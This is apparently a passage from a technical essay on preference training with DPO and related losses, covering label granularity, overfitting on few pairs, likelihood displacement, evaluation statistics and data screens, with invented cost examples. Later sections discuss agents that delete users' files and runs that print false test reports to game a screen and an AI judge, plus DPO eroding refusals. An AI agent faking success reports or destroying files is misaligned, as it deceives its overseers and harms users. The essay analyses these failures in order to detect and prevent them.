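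Truong and colleagues match each step of the better run to the step of the other run with the most similar action, tool and stored notes, without ever going backwards in the sequence. Each matched pair then gets its own DPO term. But the better run's step always counts as the preferred one, so the labels still come from the verdict on the whole run, and someone would still have to compare the matched steps to judge them individually. If a poor search query in the better run were matched with a good one in the worse run, training would favour the poor query.

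The cleaner solution is to branch both runs from a shared prefix, as Gao and colleagues do. The agent runs to step 30, and two continuations start from exactly the same state. Their first actions are directly comparable, and so are the short groups of actions that follow. The continuations then diverge, so a branched pair yields one well-matched segment label, compared with five from a five-second video pair. Getting more labels requires more branching points, each with its own continuations to run.

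A reviewer could also mark the steps of a single run as good or bad, as people would do with imaginary trajectories in the ReQueST experiments. This doesn't require a second run for comparison, but it brings back the problems of absolute marks. In these studies of language-model agents, environments and AI judges labeled the steps, not people, so it is still unknown how long a specialist would need and how often two specialists would agree about a step.

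### When good parts make a bad whole

Each part of an output can look fine while the whole fails, and the book summaries are the best-documented case. Wu and colleagues found that summaries of full books scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level, because errors from every level end up in the final text. Many of the full-book summaries read like lists of events. A summary of one passage in a detective story may also omit a clue that seems minor until the last chapter explains it. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, which a labeller comparing summaries of the passage would have had little reason to mark as wrong.

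Code has the same problem. Five modules may each be tidy and still duplicate one another's work, and the duplication may not be visible in any single step. Side effects can also fall outside the part under review. In one of the simulations used in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), self-driving cars learn to keep highway traffic fast by blocking the on-ramp. A reviewer who saw only clips of the highway would approve of the cars' behavior.

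Their paper repairs a flawed hand-written reward by learning a correction from preferences. It uses preferences between whole trajectories because of how people judge segments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people's choices fit *regret* better than the sum of rewards within a segment, which is what the usual model, also used by Christiano and colleagues, assumes. Regret is how much a segment loses compared with the best possible decisions, counting the position in which it leaves the agent.

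An example similar to one in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows the difference. An agent is three steps from its goal, and each step has a reward of −1. One segment takes two steps towards the goal, and the other takes two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will split evenly between them. But the first segment ends one step from the goal and the second ends five steps from it. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so a model based on regret predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first, which is surely closer to how people would choose.

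Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulate their labels, and calculating regret in such complex environments would have taken too much computation. Labels based on summed rewards over short segments would have differed from those real people give. This discrepancy disappears over whole trajectories that start and finish in the same state. The researchers concede that using whole trajectories makes it harder to tell which decision led to the label, and they suspect that this caused some of the noise in their results.

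This argument has less force against segment labels from real people, who already take the future into account. But it does show that their labels include forecasts. A specialist who prefers one agent's choice of database at step 20 is partly predicting how that choice will work out at step 200, and the prediction may be wrong. A developer who trains a reward model as if the labels reflected sums of reward will also misinterpret them. DPO is less exposed to this problem because, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes, the standard method for language models follows from either account of preferences.

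### Using both kinds of label

A developer can train on both the verdict on the whole output and the labels on its parts by giving each its own term in the loss. Hierarchical Preference Learning does this at three levels, and dropping any of them lowered the scores. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with book summaries, however, training on every level, including the top, did no better than training on the opening section of each book and the passages under it, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before. They had expected more training at the top level to make the summaries more coherent, but found it hard to do.

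There is also a limit to what DPO can learn when the labels conflict. The margin of the whole is the sum of the margins of its parts, so a policy can't rate every part of one run higher and the whole run lower. Suppose the reviewer prefers run A in each of *k* parts but prefers run B overall, and each label has equal weight. If every part has the same margin *x* in favour of A, the loss is

−k log σ(x) − log σ(−kx)

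which is smallest at x = 0 for any *k*. The labels cancel exactly, and the policy learns nothing from a pair that may have taken two hours to review.

Much of this conflict goes away if the reviewer reads the whole output before labelling its parts. The proposal of marriage looks right in its passage, but a reviewer who has read the chapter will mark it as an error. Likewise, a duplicate module looks like a mistake to a reviewer who remembers the first one. This gives up the main saving in the book experiments, where labellers never read the whole book, but for agent runs the developer is paying for a full review anyway. If a specialist needed ten more minutes to mark three decisive parts, each comparison in the invented agent example would cost $182.50 instead of $170. The budget would buy 109 overall verdicts with 327 segment labels, compared with 117 overall verdicts alone.

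## Training on a few hundred or a few thousand pairs

The hypothetical agent budget covers little more than a hundred comparisons, with or without segment labels. A model with billions of parameters can fit that many labels exactly without improving on new tasks.

### How hard one pair pushes

Let *m* be the implicit reward margin of a pair, so that its DPO loss is −log σ(m). The slope of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), and each training step therefore moves the policy's parameters in the direction

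β · (1 − σ(m)) · [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)]

The term in brackets is the direction that makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor 1 − σ(m) sets the size of the step. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.01 at a margin of 4.6. It never reaches zero, because a wider margin always has a slightly lower loss, so training keeps widening the margin for as long as it runs.

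The margin stops growing only if reviewers of the same pair disagree, and constructed pairs have no such disagreement. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the stopping point as log(p / (1−p)), where *p* is the share of reviewers who prefer the first output. That is 1.4 for 80% agreement and infinite for 100%. But a developer who pays $150 per review usually buys one label per pair, so the recorded agreement is always 100%. A pair on which 80% of reviewers would agree then has the same effect on the policy as a pair on which all of them would.

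Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if the difference in reward is infinite, the best policy gives the rejected output a probability of zero for every β. The penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference model therefore has no effect on where training ends. They tested this with three options, comparing each pair once, and one option beat both others. DPO moved all the probability to that option however strong they made the penalty.

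Their alternative is IPO, short for identity preference optimization. Let *h* be the difference in log-ratios before multiplying by β, so that m = βh. IPO minimises

(h − 1/(2β))²

This loss rises again once *h* passes its target, which is 5 at β = 0.1. The target for the margin is 0.5 at every β, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 62%. So β again controls how far training moves the model from the reference. With two options, a reference model that gives them equal probability, and a unanimous preference, IPO raises the preferred option's probability to 62% at β = 1 and to 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO raises it to 100% at both.

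IPO still can't distinguish a narrow win from an overwhelming one if each pair has only one label, because both get the same target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested it only on problems with three or four options and left language models to later work.

### When the preferred output becomes less likely

The DPO and IPO losses depend on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs. To increase that difference by 46, training can raise the preferred output's log-probability by 23 and lower the rejected one's by 23. It can also lower the preferred output's by 10 and the rejected one's by 56, with the same loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred output's probability likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other outputs, which no reviewer has compared.

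They reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
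| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Some of the lost probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case. But when the two answers in a pair had similar meanings, much of it often went to answers with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply increase the probability of "Yes".

For example, suppose the model represents each word by two numbers, one for how negative it is and one for how common. With invented values, "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (4, 0) and "Yes" is (−3, 1). To favour "No" over "Never", training shifts the model's internal state along the difference between them, (−1, 1). Each word's score changes by the dot product of its numbers with that shift, which is −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +4 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", as the label required, but "Yes" has gained on both, because subtracting "Never"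 from "No" cancelled what they had in common and left a shift away from negative words.

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair with what they call the CHES score. Let s⁺ be the sum of the model's internal states over the preferred output and s⁻ the sum over the rejected one. The score is

s⁺ · s⁻ − s⁺ · s⁺

They trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The preferred outputs lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability at the lowest scores. Counting the edits needed to turn one output into the other did not predict the effect. Comparing the internal states at the last token, which Han and colleagues used to summarize their film reviews, did not predict it either.

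Displacement is often harmless, and DPO improves many chat models despite it. But it did serious damage when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. For over 70% of the prompts, both sampled replies were already refusals, so the label ranked two similar answers. After DPO, the share of training prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the refusal was preferred in every pair that matched a refusal with a compliant answer.

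Several ways of saving money make similar pairs more common. Branched runs share their first steps, and finishing only the two best candidates produces two outputs with the same strengths. A CHES score requires only one pass of the model over each output, so the developer could compute it for both possible labels before paying for the review and skip a pair that would be harmful with either label.

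### What length does to one label

With β = 0.1, fitting a pair to a predicted preference of 99% requires a margin of log 99, about 4.6, and so a log-ratio difference of about 46. If both outputs are 200-token chat replies, the difference averages 0.23 per token. Split evenly between the two replies, that makes each token of the preferred reply about 12% more likely and each token of the rejected reply about 11% less likely. If both outputs are 20,000-token agent runs, the difference averages 0.0023 per token, and each token's probability needs to change by only about 0.1%.

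Changes that small can come from anything that distinguishes the two runs. The preferred run may happen to use longer variable names or list files before opening them. Suppose the reviewer chose it because the other agent deleted a directory with a 20-token command. If the change is spread evenly at 0.0023 per token, the deletion accounts for 0.046 of the required 46. The policy can fit the label almost perfectly and still be nearly as likely to delete the directory as before.

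The push also fades sooner when outputs are long. Suppose one training step moves the outputs apart by 0.001 per token. The margin of the chat pair rises to 0.02, and the factor 1 − σ(m) hardly changes. The margin of the agent pair rises to 2, which cuts the factor from 0.5 to 0.12 before training has done much to single out the decisive step.

*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same dilution in phone agents, where a few steps express the user's attitude to privacy and many others are neutral. Its method gives the important steps more weight and ignores the padding used to align the two runs. Segment labels work similarly, since a label on 500 tokens requires a difference of 0.09 per token. Wording is another distraction. An agent can write the same tool call in several valid formats, so *Agentic-DPO* (2026) treats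 the decision separately from the text that expresses it.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

With a larger β, the model has to move less to fit each pair, but DPO still has no end point. A 99% fit takes a log-ratio difference of 9.2 at β = 0.5, compared with 46 at β = 0.1. β also multiplies the gradient, and Du and colleagues point out that a larger value makes the gradient stronger at first and then makes it decline more sharply.

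Early stopping leaves the policy wherever it was when training ended, but it is hard to know when to stop. When Du and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter video model with plain DPO on 12,000 pairs, the loss dropped sharply while the model's prediction errors rose on both the preferred and the rejected clips. Later checkpoints produced clips with a grid-like blur. Judged by the training loss alone, training would have seemed to be going well. Tracking the probability of the preferred outputs, especially on held-out pairs, and looking at some new outputs give better warning.

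LoRA restricts how training can change the model by training only a small set of add-on weights. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. The smaller adapter has less capacity to memorise each pair separately. LoRA doesn't limit the margin, though, because training can keep scaling up an adjustment that fits the labels.

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) found that LoRA gave a smaller gap between training and test performance than training all the weights, but also a lower maximum performance. After supervised training followed by DPO, GPT-2 reached 90.05% accuracy on a paraphrase task when they trained all its weights and 88.48% with LoRA. However, they had 283,000 examples, so overfitting was much less of a danger than with a hundred pairs.

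Running the training several times with different random seeds can reveal a failure, though it doesn't prevent one. In the online experiments described earlier, Gemma-2B's average loss of ability probably came from individual runs that collapsed. If three runs on the same hundred pairs produce noticeably different policies, the labels aren't enough to determine what the policy should do. Repeating the training usually costs little compared with buying the data.

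### Adding a supervised loss

To stop the preferred output from losing probability, a developer can add a loss that trains the policy to imitate it. Reg-DPO, the method of Du and colleagues, does this for video. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ(m) + r · (prediction error on the preferred clip)

where the error is squared and *r* sets the strength of the added term. Let w = β(1 − σ(m)) be the weight from ordinary DPO. The gradient then pulls the model towards the preferred clip with weight w + r and pushes it away from the rejected clip with weight w. By default the team sets r = w, so the pull is always twice as strong as the push.

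In plain DPO, *w* soon fell to nearly zero. With *r* = *w*, it fell only from about 125 to 90. (β is much larger for diffusion models because their prediction errors are small.) The team tried nine settings of *r*. Small values reduced the instability, and from about *r* = *w* upwards the model improved steadily.

When both methods were trained on the 4,932 pairs of real and generated videos, people judging 495 test clips rated Reg-DPO's visual quality better than plain DPO's in 262 cases and worse in 129. With the 12,000 more varied pairs, they preferred Reg-DPO in 169 cases and plain DPO in 99, with 232 ties. Supervised training alone did worse than Reg-DPO on both sets and made the clips more static. On the first set, it lowered the score for amount of motion from 0.52 to 0.47, whereas Reg-DPO raised it to 0.54.

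A supervised term makes sense only if the preferred output is worth imitating. Adding one was safe here because every preferred clip was real footage. In an ordinary pair of generated outputs, the winner may just be the less bad of the two, and imitating a winning agent run also reinforces its mistakes. A developer could ask reviewers whether the winner is good in its own right and add the term only for pairs where they say yes.

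The term is also a limited safeguard. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores raised refusals more. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) added a supervised term with a weight of 0.5 to DPO for agents, with β at 0.1 and at most 300 small steps, but training still diverged on one of its sets of pairs.

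### Allowing for wrong labels

Noise-robust losses build in the possibility that a label is wrong. The simplest, label smoothing, treats each label as correct with probability 1 − e:

−(1−e) log σ(m) − e log σ(−m)

This is lowest at m = log((1−e)/e), so the margin again has a finite target. With e = 0.2, the target is 1.4, which requires a log-ratio difference of about 14 at β = 0.1. With e = 0.4, the target is 0.4, slightly below IPO's.

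Smoothing shrinks every margin, including those of correctly labelled pairs. Han and colleagues mention an alternative from 2024, a debiased loss for randomly flipped labels. One such loss changes the plus sign between the two terms to a minus and divides by 1 − 2e:

[−(1−e) log σ(m) + e log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

This loss equals the loss on correct labels when averaged over the random flips. That property helps little with few pairs, because the second term falls without limit as the margin grows. Training could keep lowering the loss forever by widening the margins on a hundred labels, some of them wrong, so smoothing is safer for a small dataset.

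Neither loss can identify which labels are wrong, and both assume that errors are random. If reviewers consistently overlook a kind of fault, *e* doesn't describe the resulting errors.

### Fitting a reward model first

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also suggest why the older two-stage method may overfit less than DPO. Fitting unanimous labels exactly would require infinite rewards there too, but developers regularise the reward model, so in practice it underfits and gives moderate scores. A policy trained on those scores stays closer to the reference model. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection. They offer this as an explanation of what practitioners observe, but did not test it.

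A reward model can also score outputs that nobody has reviewed, which addresses a limitation of DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows mathematically that, however low the loss gets, DPO can't be relied on to promote a good output unless the training pairs cover it. A developer could train a reward model on the expert comparisons, use it to label pairs of new outputs, and train the policy on those pairs.

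The new labels add no information about what reviewers want and only spread the existing information over more outputs, with errors. If the reward model orders 65% of closely matched pairs correctly, each of its labels is worth (2 × 0.65 − 1)² = 0.09 of a correct one, so a thousand would be worth 90 correct labels if the errors were independent. The errors won't be independent, because the same model produces all the labels and will repeat its mistakes.

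The approach is most promising when unreviewed outputs already exist or cost little. A thousand new pairs of agent runs cost $1,100 at $0.55 per run, but at $10 per run they cost $20,000, which is the whole hypothetical budget. The approach also needs a good reward model, and Shum and colleagues' coding judge was unreliable with fewer than 5,000 training runs. With a hundred comparisons, adjusting an existing judge would be more sensible than training one from scratch.

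Training against a weak reward model can make a policy worse even as its reward scores rise. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with DeBERTa, a small reward model, often won more than 90% of comparisons scored by DeBERTa, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks dropped by over 10 points. A developer should therefore keep some expert comparisons out of training, check the reward model on them, and check it again on the trained policy's outputs, which may look quite different.

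### How results change with the number of pairs

Han and colleagues' 1/n rule implies that four times as many pairs should cut the policy's shortfall to a quarter. Wills and colleagues add a component to the shortfall that doesn't shrink with more pairs. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, and 70% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 84% should then prefer A to C. If only 70% do, no set of rewards fits all three figures, and more labels or a bigger model won't help. With a few hundred pairs, sampling error is probably the larger problem.

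Experiments with the smallest datasets suggest that gains are unreliable. Han and colleagues' film-review model improved with 175 pairs. But *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), which trained a model to detect polarising text, got worse results after DPO on 170 to 260 unfiltered pairs. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.810 to between 0.799 and 0.802. Feng and Yang trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets and increased their pairs from 65 to 325 by comparing each original with five generated continuations. The larger set still covered only 65 poems and brought no gain, so extra comparisons on the same task are a poor substitute for new tasks.

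*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement* trained agents on sets of pairs in the low thousands. It made each pair by editing unnecessary steps out of an agent run and labelling the edited version as better. A set of 1,175 pairs gave the best accuracy, and one of 1,322 gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. The largest set, with 4,446 pairs, made training diverge. These sets came from different kinds of edit, so the comparison is better evidence about the edits than about the number of pairs.

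*DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents* (2025) trained agents to operate a desktop, using two sets of preference pairs separately and then combined. With up to 15 actions per task, the combined set raised the overall score by 35%, compared with 33% and 22% for the separate sets. The absolute gain was small, from about 6.9 to 9.33. All three trained agents did worse with a limit of 50 actions than with 15, which suggests that training on shorter tasks may not carry over to longer ones.

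For video, Du and colleagues' experiments used 4,932 and 12,000 pairs, but with different footage, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. The *DenseDPO* test with half and twice the segment labels comes closest to doing so. For 3D, DeepMesh provides only one data point, at 5,000 pairs. For images, *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) compared 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs and found substantial gains already at 10,000, but that is still far more pairs than a developer could buy at $170 each.

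### Whether fewer, better pairs are enough

The most systematic evidence for using fewer pairs comes from chat. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models on half of a dataset and measured the DPO loss on each pair in the other half, defining difficult pairs as those with high loss. Different models learned the pairs in much the same order, so difficulty doesn't depend only on the particular training run. Training on only the easiest 60% of a 7,000-pair dataset, or the easiest 50% of a larger one, beat training on the full dataset for all four models tested. On the larger dataset, the method raised win rates by 9–16% over ordinary DPO.

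They argue that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity, citing the fact that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. They also reversed the labels on the hardest 40%, which did not help, and concluded that labelling errors were not the main cause. However, this test can't rule out that many of the hard pairs are near-ties with essentially random labels, because reversing those labels would just produce another random set.

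This can be consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that small-margin pairs train best, because the two measures differ. A small margin means the policy can't predict which output is preferred, whereas a loss above log 2 means it predicted the wrong one even after training on similar pairs. Some pairs can be uncertain before training and still easy to learn, and those are presumably the ones to look for.

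Gao and colleagues' method doesn't save money on reviews, because it needs labels on all the pairs before it can discard any. Keeping 60% of 117 agent comparisons would leave 70, at an effective price of about $284 each. The models that measure difficulty would also each train on fewer than 60 pairs, which would make their difficulty ranking unreliable.

In two studies of expensive outputs, models trained on less data did better than models trained on more. When Du and colleagues combined their 4,932 real-video pairs with as many human-labelled ones, people preferred the model trained on the real-video pairs alone in 240 cases and the model with twice the data in 142. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) trained command-line agents to imitate another model's runs, without using preference pairs. After training on all the short runs,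 adding a well-chosen half of the long runs produced more reliable agents than adding all of them.

How the pairs are constructed can matter even when their number is fixed. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compared ways of ranking the same candidates, using the same model, training recipe and number of pairs (4,000) each time. The policy trained on pairs ranked with a strict pass-or-fail gate met the target in 31.1% of attempts, compared with 13.4% for the policy trained on pairs ranked by a simple sum of scores. The same gate also judged the results, which favours the first policy, but the gap is large.

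It also matters how evenly the comparisons are spread across pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three outputs whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy too simple to represent all three correctly. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the best output the highest probability, 48%. With 50 comparisons of the first and third outputs and only 5 of each other pair, it gave the best output the lowest probability, 21%. The second dataset was twice as large, but it led the policy to fit the most frequent pair at the expense of the others. A developer who draws several comparisons from one pool of outputs should spread them evenly across those outputs.

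Other results suggest, however, that simply removing pairs rarely helps. In the polarisation study, training on the unfiltered set at four different sizes never beat the model without DPO. The best DPO system in that study scored 0.816 using pairs filtered by an AI judge, although the study attributes this result to both the quality and the volume of pairs. The combined set worked best for desktop agents, and more segment labels gave better results in *DenseDPO*. Extra pairs seem to help when they are about as good as the existing ones and cover something new. They do harm when they add poor winners, random labels or distinctions that the model can't learn.

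This favours screening pairs before review over discarding them afterwards when the budget is small. *FinTrace* (2026) uses one form of filtering for long financial tasks, comparing each of the model's runs with a reference run and keeping the pair only if an AI judge prefers the reference. This removes ambiguous pairs cheaply, but it also removes every case in which the model found a better solution than the reference.

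### Evaluating with few comparisons

Suppose reviewers compare the trained policy with the old one on 100 new tasks and prefer the trained policy 60 times. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 50% to 70%. This result is encouraging but not quite conclusive, because if the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

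The next table shows the confidence interval when the trained policy wins 60% of comparisons, using Wilson's formula because it is more accurate for small samples. The cost assumes two new $10 runs and one $150 review per comparison.

| Comparisons | Wins | 95% confidence interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 41–77% | $4,250 |
| 100 | 60 | 50–69% | $17,000 |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% | $68,000 |

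If the trained policy's true win rate is 60%, the developer needs about 194 comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At a true rate of 70%, about 47 are enough, and they cost just under $8,000, or about 40% of a $20,000 budget. That budget can't cover 194 comparisons, so the developer can confirm only large improvements.

Cross-validation gets some evidence from the training pairs themselves. The developer divides the 117 comparisons into five groups, trains five policies that each leave out a different group, and checks whether each policy's implicit reward margin correctly predicts the winners in the group left out. This needs no new outputs or reviews. All comparisons on the same task have to go in the same group, or the test will partly measure memorization.

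Wills and colleagues study the same kind of accuracy, which measures whether training made the preferred output more likely *relative to the rejected one*. They explain that both outputs may have become less likely, so a policy can score well and still generate worse outputs. The loss is even less informative. They prove that accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss) below the best possible accuracy, where excess loss is the loss minus the lowest possible loss. An excess of 0.02 therefore still allows accuracy to be 20 percentage points below the best possible.

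The developer can use cross-validation to discard clearly bad settings and keep the expensive comparisons for one final test of new outputs. If that test were used to choose among many candidates, the winner's score would tend to overstate its quality. For example, if ten policies are all as good as the old one and each is compared with it 100 times, the top scorer will win about 58 comparisons on average.

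Repeated sampling can easily reduce one source of noise when outputs can be scored automatically. Feng and Yang generated sonnets from each checkpoint with 20 random seeds and reported the spread, so readers can see whether a gain exceeds the variation between seeds. But they had only 12 test poems, and more samples of the same poems can't show how the model would do on others. Repeated reviews of the same task have a similar limit. If a developer makes four comparisons on each of 25 tasks, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 comparisons give only as much information as 40 independent ones, so it is better to use 100 different tasks.

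## Failures that selection keeps out of the data

A win rate leaves out every failure that no reviewer saw. The budget limits how many runs reviewers see, and screens, early stopping and acquisition rules determine which ones. A failure may be too rare to appear in those runs, or a screen may remove it. A screen and an AI judge may also both misclassify it as good work. Selective sampling may make a failure look more or less common than it is.

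### Rare failures in a small sample

In the invented agent example, 117 comparisons show the specialist 234 runs. Suppose the agent occasionally deletes a user's files, but not in any of those runs. If the true rate is *q* and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − q)²³⁴. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/234) ≈ 1.3%

A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the bound at 3 divided by the number of runs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses it to estimate that a tester needs a few hundred runs per condition to show that an agent does damage in under 1% of runs.

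A bound of 1.3% is weak reassurance, because at that rate the chance of at least one deletion in the next 100 runs is 72%. The table shows how often reviewers would miss a failure altogether, with and without a screen that removes nine in ten cases before review.

| Share of runs with the failure | Chance that 234 runs show none | Chance with the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 31% | 89% |
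| 2% | 0.9% | 63% |
| 5% | under 0.01% | 31% |

Serious failures could plausibly occur in as many as 2% of outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the GPT-5 documents that had lost to a professional's, and the experts called about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Because GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, these failures made up at most about 2% of all its documents. Reviewers would almost certainly see such a failure in 234 unscreened runs, but probably would not see one after the screen.

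These figures assume that the runs are independent, but two runs on the same task often are not. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating repeated rollouts on one task as independent trials. If both runs on a task always failed together, the developer would have only 117 independent observations. The upper bound would rise to 2.5%, and the chance of missing a 0.5% failure from 31% to 56%. The figures also assume that the tasks resemble those users will bring.

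For harm that takes several steps, a clean record can be even harder to interpret. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a task with four milestones, such as finding a password and then using it. A tester starts the agent ten times at each milestone, and it always fails. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at single milestones. If the agent keeps its progress, that bound holds for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent is no more capable in real use than in the test, which the test can't check.

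Fixing this with more reviews is expensive. Suppose checking a single run costs $75, half the price of a comparison, and generating it costs $10. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean runs, which would cost about $25,400, more than the whole budget.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information out of each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces a bad reply, even if no bad reply has appeared yet. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it. Their forecasts of misuse from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The forecasts depend heavily on which prompts happen to be in the small set.

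Estimating these probabilities by repeated sampling would be unaffordable at $10 per run. But Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes a single pass of the model. A developer could similarly replay a logged run up to a risky moment and calculate the probability that the agent would next write a particular destructive command. At the token price assumed earlier, this would cost about 40 cents for a long run. The method works only for failures the developer can write down in advance, and Jones and colleagues did not try it on long agent runs.

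### Screens that remove a kind of output

A more common failure would appear in the data many times unless a screen removed it. Suppose 5% of runs leave the project unable to build. In 117 unscreened comparisons, about 11 would pair a broken run with a working one, and the policy would learn from those labels to avoid the fault. If a screen first removed 90% of the broken runs, only about one such pair would remain.

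The screen has changed the dataset but not the policy, which still breaks the build in 5% of its runs. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected outputs in its pairs and of similar outputs, but it does little to lower the probability of a failure that never appears in those pairs. It may even make that failure more likely, since the probability removed from reviewed outputs can go to outputs that nobody has compared. If the same screen also runs in production, users are mostly protected and the developer pays for some repeated runs. Otherwise the failure reaches users about as often as before.

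Selection can also remove good outputs. Selecting on early scores is especially risky, since the rubric that Yao and colleagues used in training agreed with the final tests on only about 60–65% of pairs. A selection rule can also skew the data in ways nobody intended. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) examined which chat pairs several selection strategies kept, and found that two of the strategies strongly favoured pairs in which the preferred reply was much longer than the rejected one. A policy trained on those pairs would get few examples in which the shorter reply was better.

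The cheapest remedy is to log everything the screen discards, with its score and the reason. A 131,000-token trajectory is only about half a megabyte of text, so storage costs almost nothing. The developer can pair a discarded run with a surviving run on the same task and label the survivor as better, as DeepMesh does when only one of two meshes is sound. These labels are only as accurate as the screen, so a specialist should check some of them. Checking 20 randomly chosen discarded runs would cost $1,500. If none were good, the developer could be 95% confident that at most about 14% of all discarded runs are good.

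When the developer stops a run early, the log contains only its beginning. To learn how such runs would have ended, the developer has to finish some of them as an audit sample. In the plan with early stopping, the developer starts eight runs per task, finishes the two with the highest scores, and has a budget for 108 comparisons. The developer would pick 12 of the 108 tasks at random before any scoring and finish two randomly chosen runs on each. The specialist would compare these pairs like any others, without knowing which belong to the audit.

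An audit comparison costs the same $185 as the others, and its label can also be used for training. The only loss is therefore the difference in usefulness between a selected pair and a random one. If a selected pair is 1.2 times as useful, the loss over the whole audit is equivalent to two comparisons. There is no loss if selection adds nothing, as Oh and colleagues found for the rule they tested on chat.

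The audit's twelve comparisons cover 24 runs, which is enough to reliably find only common failures that the screen removes. If the screen removes a kind of run that makes up 10% of the agent's output, the audit has a 92% chance of including at least one. For a kind that makes up 0.5%, the chance is 11%.

### When the screen and the judge make the same mistake

The screen gives some failures high scores because they resemble good work, so selecting the highest-scoring runs makes these failures more common. Suppose 1% of runs exploit a weakness in the screen, for example by printing a convincing but false test report, and always get the top score. If the developer keeps the best of *n* runs, the chance of keeping one of these runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 8% with eight candidates and 47% with 64.

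Experiments on language models show the same pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used a reward model to choose the best of N answers and found that the quality of the chosen answer rose and then fell as N increased. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that this problem is inevitable with this kind of selection when N is large. Reward models can overrate fluent text. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes tests in which models that score reasoning step by step still gave well-written steps high scores after the testers had corrupted their content.

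Selection that favors false test reports can help if a person makes the final comparison. With eight candidates per task, a false report would appear in about 8 of the 108 comparisons, compared with about 2 if the developer picked runs at random. A specialist who checks the reports therefore gets about four times as many chances to reject a false one, though they may still overlook the failure. If an AI judge labels the pairs and also accepts the false reports, training rewards the policy for writing them.

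Combining two imperfect models therefore gives less protection than their separate error rates suggest. Suppose the screen passes 20% of bad runs and the judge, on its own, would approve 20%. If their errors were independent, 4% of bad runs would get past both. But if the judge approves 70% of the bad runs that the screen has passed, 14% get past both.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong, using answers from two public leaderboards.

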